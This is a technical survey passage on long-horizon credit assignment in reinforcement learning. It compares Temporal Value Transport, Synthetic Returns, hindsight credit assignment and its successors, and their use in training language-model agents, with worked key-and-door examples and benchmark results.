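In Active Visual Match, the agent searches two rooms for a coloured square in phase 1 and chooses the same colour from four in phase 3. The right choice gives a reward of 10 and a wrong one gives 1, so guessing averages 3.25. When apples gave no reward, the memory agent solved the task without TVT as long as its discount factor was close to 1. When each apple gave one point, it learned slowly. With the full apple-reward variance of 630, every comparison agent failed to learn to search, and the memory agent at γ = 0.96 scored about 4.5 only because it sometimes saw the square by accident. The agent with TVT learned to search for the square, faster than the memory agent had when apples gave no reward. Its read strength began to cross the threshold before it was reliably earning the final reward, as the proposed mechanism requires.

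Key-to-Door tests the same idea on an action that changes the world. The agent can act without memory but needs it to predict whether it will be rewarded at the door. Using memory for this prediction was enough to trigger the splice events, and only the agent with TVT learned to fetch the key reliably. Agents with a plain LSTM and almost no discounting also learned the task when the variance of the apple reward was low, but they got worse as Hung and colleagues raised that variance from 25 to 361. Fixing the number of apples while keeping the average reward the same made learning much easier, which suggests that the main obstacle was the variance of the apple reward more than its size.

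In phase 1 of Key-to-Door, the return that TVT learns from had nearly a hundred times less variance than the undiscounted return. Hung and colleagues attribute this to discounting, which any agent can use. TVT's contribution is to preserve the signal from the door despite the discounting.

In a five-phase task that combined the two problems, the agent had to take a key, collect apples, open a door to see a colour, collect more apples and then match the colour. TVT solved it by moving value back in two jumps, from the final choice to the sight of the colour and from there to the key. The other agents did no better than chance at the final choice. TVT also worked when every outcome in phase 3 was a penalty and the best the agent could do was choose the smallest.

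On the control tasks, which needed no long-term credit assignment, the agent with TVT mostly matched the memory agent without TVT. It did slightly worse on Arbitrary Visuomotor Mapping, where the agent must remember which direction goes with each picture. The 2018 supplement also reports a modest drop in performance on a navigation task. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, which requires a long sequence of actions before any reward, the mechanism never triggered.

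### Bias and spurious recall

Hung and colleagues call TVT a heuristic and acknowledge that it biases the objective when a task needs only short-term credit assignment. An agent may recall a moment because it resembles the present or helps with navigation, and TVT will reward that moment whether or not it contributed to later reward. TVT also sends back the entire predicted value, including value from rewards unrelated to the recalled step.

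RUDDER preserves the best policies by keeping each episode's total reward unchanged. TVT adds reward, so it has no such guarantee. Suppose that, in the example, leaving the key gave 8 points immediately. Taking the key would still be better, with an expected total of 60 against 59, but with TVT step 1 would receive 7.2 for taking the key and 8.72 for leaving it, so the agent would learn to leave it. TVT can also exaggerate the difference between actions, because the agent makes three memory reads at once and each can transport value independently. If all three recalled step 1 in the original example, without the 8 points, the difference would be 19.4, more than twice the true 9.

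The read-strength threshold, the exclusion of recent steps and a small penalty on strong reads all reduce spurious transport. Temporal Value Transport is still biased, but so is discounting, which hides the distant reward almost completely in these tasks. It is therefore reasonable to accept a different bias that ranks the actions correctly. This argument works well for the three-phase tasks, where phase 1 gives no reward and only the ranking matters, but it is weaker where an immediate reward competes with a distant one.

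A more principled version may be possible for actions that gather information. Strauss, Sotirakis and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity*, define the credit for an observation as its value of information, which is how much better the agent can expect to do at a later decision with the observation than without it. They add this credit to the agent's estimated return without the observation, and prove that the sum never exceeds the best achievable value of the action that obtained the observation. The learner can therefore use the sum as a minimum for its estimate of that value.

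The proof assumes exact quantities, though, and errors in learned estimates could make the minimum too high. Strauss and colleagues have not yet tested the algorithm. The algorithm also doesn't cover the key, because knowing about the key doesn't change what the agent should do at the door.

### Synthetic Returns

Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, replaced recall with regression. Their criticism of TVT was that it has no model of which past state explains which part of a reward, and that it needs the action and the recall to fall within the same stretch of training data. Their method trains three small networks, c, b and g, to predict the reward at each step by minimising

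( rₜ − g(sₜ) Σₖ c(sₖ) − b(sₜ) )²

where the sum runs over all earlier states. The term b(sₜ) is what the present state predicts by itself, c(sₖ) is what an earlier state adds, and g(sₜ), between 0 and 1, determines whether earlier states matter now. Once trained, c needs only the current state, so the agent can receive the "synthetic return" c(sₜ) as soon as it reaches a state, long before the real reward arrives.

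In the key-and-door example, again with the key hidden, the present state explains each apple reward, so apples add no noise to the prediction at the door. If g is 1 at the door and 0 elsewhere, the best fit gives taking the key a contribution 9 points higher than leaving it, which is the true difference. The fit is not unique, because halving g and doubling every c gives the same predictions. When several earlier states predict the same reward, the loss also does not determine which of them gets the credit.

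The method solved a small grid version of Key-to-Door that the same agent could not solve without it. Its best-known result is on Atari Skiing, where RUDDER had made practically no difference. The agent reached human performance in under 1.5 billion steps, while the best run of Agent57, the previous record holder, took 43.5 billion. But Raposo and colleagues reported the best four of 40 runs from a search over settings, and results varied widely between runs. The Skiing agent also learned from synthetic returns alone. In other tasks the agent receives the task's own rewards as well, so it can count the same reward twice. Raposo and colleagues found no harm from this in practice, because a low discount factor leaves little of a distant reward in the early state's ordinary return.

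### Recall in language-model agents

Two works from October 2026 apply similar ideas to language models that act through software tools. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) marks the turns in which an agent changed something, such as data in an app, and stores the text that the tool returned. When the run ends, the method compares the run's final text with the stored texts by the cosine similarity of their word counts. The six most similar turns share most of the credit, and every other turn keeps a small minimum weight. These weights multiply the advantage of the whole run.

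On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in apps, a 7-billion-parameter model succeeded in 45.8 per cent of attempts at the final training step, compared with 35.4 per cent with uniform credit. Each figure comes from a single training run with 48 attempts at the final step, so the difference is 22 successes versus 17. The gain came from tasks of medium difficulty, while success on the easiest tasks fell from 58 to 50 per cent. Selvakumar presents the result as a demonstration, not as confirmation. Similar word counts are also weaker evidence of relevance than TVT's recall, which the agent learns because it improves predictions.

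The statistical evidence is stronger for a version that does not use similarity search and tests which parts of the state the agent's actions control. In the experiment, the agent decides whether to repair a watch and learns 50 steps later whether the repair paid off. Over 20 seeds, this version needed an average of 1,532 episodes to choose correctly 95 per cent of the time, while RUDDER needed 3,327. The task suits the test well because it has two actions, five state variables and one decision that matters.

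*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to TVT, because the agent itself identifies the moments that mattered. The paper trains models to answer hard questions by searching through documents. When a run becomes too long for the model's context, the model writes a summary and continues from that. It also lists the few turns whose findings were decisive, and this list determines how credit is assigned.

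A model could exploit this by citing everything, so the method checks the citations against the other attempts at the same question, 16 in all. It multiplies the advantage of each cited turn as follows:

- In a successful attempt, the weight is normally 1.5. It rises to 2.5 if at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite a matching turn, and falls to 1 if any failed attempt cites one.
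- In a failed attempt, the weight is normally 1. If at least two failed attempts and no successful ones cite a matching turn, it starts at 1.5 and declines to 1 during training.

Turns that the model does not cite keep a weight of 1. Two searches match if the documents they return overlap sufficiently.

The table shows accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of multi-step document search, for two sizes of the Qwen3 model. ECHO, the strongest competing method, lets the model choose which earlier turns to keep in its context and credits those turns when the attempt succeeds.

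| Training method | 32 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.3 | 27.7 |
| ECHO | 41.4 | 32.1 |
| Self-Credit | 47.0 | 40.6 |
| Self-Credit without comparison between attempts | 41.0 | 28.9 |
| Self-Credit without the penalty for repeated failures | 34.9 | 26.5 |
| Self-Credit with random citations | 38.6 | 32.5 |

The full method also led on two other search benchmarks, by 4.9 points on GAIA and 4.7 on xBench-DeepSearch. The BrowseComp-Plus test has only 83 questions, so the lead over ECHO is about five questions for the larger model and seven for the smaller one. The ablations suggest that the model's citations alone are not enough. For the smaller model, random citations checked against other attempts did better than its own unchecked citations.

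Both language-model methods multiply the advantage of a whole run, whereas TVT adds a value predicted at recall. In the key-and-door task, an agent that takes the key but finds few apples gets a negative advantage. A larger weight on step 1 would only discourage taking the key more, since it amplifies the noise at that step along with the signal. This problem matters less for document search, where only the final answer earns a reward.

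Yin and colleagues also assume that turns contribute independently to the outcome, which they acknowledge is an approximation, since opening a document depends on the search that found it. Summaries are also hard to credit. Zhang lists credit for storing, retrieving and updating information as an open problem for language-model agents. Self-Credit automatically gives extra credit to every summary in a successful run, so a summary that left out a crucial fact gets the same credit as one that kept it.

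## How does hindsight credit assignment judge an action by its outcome?

Temporal Value Transport assigns credit through recall, whereas hindsight credit assignment (HCA) uses a probability to measure how much an action contributed to an outcome. A value function predicts what will follow an action, and *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) reverses that order by estimating how likely it is that the agent had taken the action, given what followed.

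Two of the criticisms that "Hindsight Credit Assignment" makes of standard methods explain the reversal. These methods use time as a proxy for relevance, as in discounting. They also estimate an action's value only from episodes in which the agent took that action, although the same episodes could provide information about the alternatives.

### From Bayes' rule to credit

The hindsight distribution h(a|s,y) is the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given that it later reached state y. By Bayes' rule,

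h(a|s,y) = π(a|s) P(y|s,a) / P(y|s)

Dividing both sides by π(a|s) gives

h(a|s,y) / π(a|s) = P(y|s,a) / P(y|s)

The right-hand side divides the chance of reaching y after action a by the chance under the policy as a whole. The ratio is above 1 if the action made y more likely, below 1 if it made y less likely, and 1 if it made no difference.

Weighting each later reward by this ratio gives the action value:

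Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[ Σₖ γᵏ (h(a|s,sₜ₊ₖ) / π(a|s)) rₜ₊ₖ ], with k ≥ 1

The average runs over all episodes that pass through s, whichever action the agent took there, so a single episode updates the estimates for every action. In the advantage formula, the weight becomes the ratio minus 1, so rewards that the action did not affect drop out.

Learning h is a classification problem. A network receives an earlier and a later state and predicts which action the agent took in the earlier one. This is usually easier than modelling the environment, because there are far fewer actions than states.

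A second version replaces the later state with the return G:

A(s,a) = E[ (1 − π(a|s) / h(a|s,G)) G ]

This average covers only episodes in which the agent took action a. The return version needs no value function, but its theorem requires h(a|s,G) to be positive for every return that can occur under the policy.

### The key and the door

Suppose the state does not show whether the agent has the key, as in the Temporal Value Transport example, and the last state shows only whether the door gave its reward. The door gives the reward in 55 per cent of episodes, and the agent has the key in 50 of every 55 of those episodes.

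| | Take the key | Leave the key |
|---|---|---|
| h, given that the door paid | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| h/π | 1.82 | 0.18 |
| Door's part of Q: 0.55 × 10 × h/π | 10 | 1 |

The states among the apples carry no information about the key, so their ratio is 1 and the apple rewards cancel in the advantage. With an exact h, about 8 episodes in total are enough to tell the two actions apart, whereas comparing average returns takes 280.

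In the return version, by contrast, if we ignore the apples, an agent with the key always gets a return of 10, so its estimated advantage is always (1 − 0.5/0.909) × 10 = +4.5. Without the key, the return is 10 in one episode in ten, which gives an estimate of (1 − 0.5/0.091) × 10 = −45, and 0 in the others, which gives an estimate of 0. The average is the correct −4.5, but the estimate is noisier than the door reward itself.

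If the door never gave a reward without the key, h(leave|10) would be zero and the theorem's condition would fail. Leaving the key would then always get an estimate of 0, although its true advantage would be −5. Adding the apples restores the condition, because enough apples can make up for a missing key, but it also makes the return almost uninformative about whether the agent took the key. If the apple totals follow a bell curve, a return of 60 raises the probability that the agent took the key only from 0.5 to 0.52.

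### Three small tasks

Harutyunyan and colleagues compared both versions with ordinary policy-gradient methods on three small tasks, averaging 100 runs in each case.

In the first task, the agent moves along a chain of states, and in each state it can take a shortcut straight to the goal or a step along a longer path. Every step gives a reward of -1 and the goal gives 1. The state version was the fastest to switch to the shortcut. It helped most when the policy rarely took the shortcut, because episodes along the long path also improved the estimate for the shortcut.

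In the delayed-effect task, the first choice determines whether the last state gives a reward or a penalty, and the states in between look the same either way. When both methods bootstrapped from those states, HCA learned the task but the ordinary method did not. According to the appendix, however, an exact h would be uninformative here. HCA succeeded because h adapted faster than the policy while both were still learning. When the methods used complete returns and the intermediate rewards were noisy, the state version handled the noise best. The return version did about as well as the baseline because it had to model the noise to interpret the return.

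The third task has no delay. Each of two actions usually leads to its own state but sometimes to the other action's state, and the rewards of the two states overlap. Both versions beat the ordinary policy gradient. When the experimenters hid the identity of the state, only the return version still beat the policy gradient, because the state version had nothing useful to condition on.

### Atari and unstable ratios

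Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the state version to Atari games, where a direct implementation barely learned. They found that h learned too slowly, which held back the policy, and that the lack of a baseline left the variance high. Negative returns could also make the policy collapse. An untrained h ignores the later state, so a negative return pushes the policy away from h. If this continues, all the probability ends up on the action that is least likely under h.

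Their repaired version starts h from the policy's probabilities and learns only a correction. It also replaces each reward with its TD residual, and in some games it caps h at three times the policy's probability. They compared it with A2C, a standard policy-gradient method with a value function, on 32 games with three runs each. HCA did better on 10 games, about as well on 8 and worse on 12, and it never improved on random play in the other 2.

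These results provide little evidence about how HCA handles long delays, because the trained network mostly credited actions shortly before a reward and gave almost no credit to distant ones. In StarGunner, A2C did as well as HCA when its advantage estimates were cut off after five steps. The BeamRider results are better evidence for HCA, because none of the four fixed cut-offs that Alipov and colleagues tried matched it.

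The return version has h in the denominator, so small errors in h can become large errors in credit. In *Hindsight-DICE* (Velu, Vaidyanath and Arumugam, 2023), the ratio π/h ranged from 0.006 to 4.019 at one square of a small grid world. Clipping the ratio between 0 and 1 made training steadier but slower. Hindsight-DICE instead trains a separate network to estimate the ratio. It uses a method from off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well one policy would do from data that another policy collected. When all rewards were delayed to the end of the episode, Hindsight-DICE beat PPO in grid worlds, Lunar Lander and two of four simulated-robot tasks, and roughly matched it in the other two.

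But the stabilised ratios lose much of the information about credit. At that square, going right leads to a diamond and going left leads into a fire. If the agent goes right but the episode ends with a return of −100, the direct ratio of 4.019 gives an advantage of (1 − 4.019) × (−100) = +302, which correctly encourages going right. Hindsight-DICE gives a ratio of 0.139 for both directions, so both get an advantage of −86. The main experiments cap the ratio at 1, so no action in an episode with a negative return can get positive credit. The better learning curves are therefore hard to attribute to better hindsight.

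### What should the agent condition on?

A state detailed enough to act on usually contains traces of earlier actions, whether or not those actions mattered. In the original key-and-door example, the state shows the key at every step. Given any later state, h is then 1 for the action the agent took and 0 for the other, so every apple gets a weight of 2 or 0. HCA becomes REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient with no baseline, and needs about 1,650 episodes, compared with 8 when the key is hidden.

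*Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, 2023) proves that this happens whenever each sequence of actions leads to a different state. Alipov and colleagues had seen a milder form in BeamRider, where h credited the agent for staying still just before a hit, because the later state included the ship's position as well as the exploding target.

Meulemans and colleagues' method, counterfactual contribution analysis (COCOA), conditions on the reward itself, or on features that a network learns while predicting rewards. The gradient is unbiased as long as the information it conditions on includes everything needed to predict the reward. They also prove that, when there is one decision at the start and one reward at the end, the gradient's variance falls as that information reveals less about past actions.

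On a one-dimensional Key-to-Door task with 100 steps between key and door, COCOA with exact hindsight probabilities succeeded almost immediately, as fast as a method with perfect action values, while both versions of HCA did barely better than REINFORCE. COCOA also learned fastest when every method had to learn its own estimates. A value function has to predict the rewards from the apples and the treasure together, whereas COCOA can learn that the key has no effect on the apples and ignore them. When some apples were worth as much as the treasure, conditioning on the reward alone worked less well than conditioning on learned features, which still distinguished the two.

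Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, found that COCOA still has a source of noise because it applies hindsight weights only to later rewards and credits the immediate reward in full to the action taken. When immediate rewards are noisy, this slows learning even if h is exact. Their version, R-HCA, also weights the immediate reward.

Another experiment varied delay and noise separately in a game where the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling fruit. When the paddle froze after 4 of the 39 steps and the irrelevant rewards were large, R-HCA learned well, while an ordinary actor-critic with λ = 0.8 failed almost entirely. With smaller irrelevant rewards, the actor-critic did best at nearly every delay. It also far outperformed every hindsight method in Lunar Lander with its usual undelayed rewards. Hindsight therefore seems to help when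 long delays and heavy noise occur together, but delay alone is not enough.

### Separating skill from luck

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) uses hindsight to improve the baseline. It gives the value function information from later in the episode, so that the baseline can account for good or bad luck. In the key-and-door example, the baseline could be the apples the agent actually collected plus 5.5, the average door reward. Taking the key then gets a credit of +4.5 every time. Leaving it gets −5.5 in nine episodes out of ten and +4.5 in the tenth, an average of −4.5, and the apples no longer add noise. But the later information must not reveal the action. If the baseline also included the door's actual reward, it would subtract the credit that the key should get. The method therefore trains the hindsight information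 to carry as little as possible about the action.

### Hindsight in language-model agents

Language models can estimate hindsight probabilities without a separate network. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, March 2026) introduced HCAPO, which adds the successful outcome of a finished run to the model's prompt and uses the same model to compute how probable each of its actions is, given that outcome. Actions that score above the average for the run get extra credit, which HCAPO adds to GRPO's uniform advantage.

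HCAPO raised the success rate of the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on WebShop, a simulated online shop, from 66.1 per cent with GRPO to 73.8 per cent. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the rate rose from 77.6 to 91.4 per cent, and to 96.9 per cent when HCAPO also spread credit over neighbouring steps.

The score is only loosely related to the ratio h/π, though. The denominator should be the probability of the same action without knowledge of the outcome, which the PPO-style update already requires. HCAPO instead divides by the average hindsight score of all the run's steps. A routine action that the model would take anyway can therefore score well above average, even though its true ratio is about 1. Zhang objects more generally that knowing the outcome does not by itself separate luck from cause.

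Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, criticise HCAPO's cost. Its extra pass through the model raised the time for assigning credit to about 10 seconds, the longest of any method they compared. Their alternative, from September, needs no such pass. If a run either succeeds or fails, and each action leads to exactly one next state s′, the hindsight ratio simplifies to

h(a|s,success) / π(a|s) = Φ(s′) / Φ(s)

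where Φ(s) is the probability of eventual success from state s. In the key-and-door example, counting a paid door as success, Φ is 0.55 at the start, 1 with the key and 0.1 without it. The ratios are again 1.82 and 0.18. GraphHCA uses their logarithms, +0.60 and −1.70, as credit.

Zhu and colleagues point out that Φ is the policy's value function. In this setting, hindsight credit is therefore the change in the logarithm of value, similar to RUDDER's ideal reward, which is the change in value itself. GraphHCA's practical contribution is its method of estimating Φ. It merges identical states from all attempts at a task into one graph and passes success probabilities backwards along the observed transitions, with a discount that penalises detours. It then compares the actions that different attempts took from the same state.

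GraphHCA's success rate on ALFWorld was up to 24.6 points higher than GRPO's and up to 4.7 points higher than the best competing step-level method's. It also led on WebShop and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. These benchmarks suit GraphHCA because separate attempts often reach identical states. A state that appears only once gets no step-level credit, so the method would fall back on GRPO in open-ended tasks where states rarely repeat.

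### A comparison on tasks with known causes

In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (July 2026), Li, Lee and Bareinboim compared their own method with PPO, REINFORCE and eight credit assignment methods, including both versions of HCA, counterfactual credit assignment, COCOA, Hindsight-DICE, RUDDER and Synthetic Returns. They chose the tasks used to test their own method against the others.

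The method uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a team's result by averaging what each member adds to every possible subteam. The members are the actions of one episode. To measure what a group of actions contributed, the method reruns the episode with those actions resampled from the policy. It keeps the original chance events wherever the state and action match the original, so that luck common to both runs cancels out. This would not remove the apple noise from the original key-and-door example, because changing the first action changes whether every later state shows the key, and the rerun would therefore draw new apples.

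In the SkillLuck task, the first of 100 actions selects one of two branches. The final action decides whether the agent gets a reward of 1 on the skill branch, while a coin toss decides it on the luck branch. Without added noise, several of the older methods did at least as well as the Shapley method, but HCA failed because both branches end in the same observation. When Li and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward, the Shapley method had the highest success rate over 50 runs, and PPO and REINFORCE failed.

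They also report that only their method assigned credit correctly in a small version of this task, but this result depends on their definition of correct credit. They require the first action to get more credit in a successful skill episode than in a lucky one. Under the random policy they used, both branches give a reward half the time, so the first action's true advantage is zero on either branch, and a perfect estimate of that advantage would fail their test.

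The second task, Combinatorial Lock, requires up to 25 correct actions in a row, and each step offers a smaller immediate reward for giving up. Every method started with one successful episode in memory. All the older methods had failed by the time the chain reached 15 steps. Only the Shapley method worked on chains longer than 10, and only when combined with a replay system that favours important stretches of past episodes. Even then, its performance fell on the longest chains. It used 16 simulated reruns per episode, so it needed fewer episodes than the other methods but not fewer simulated steps in total.
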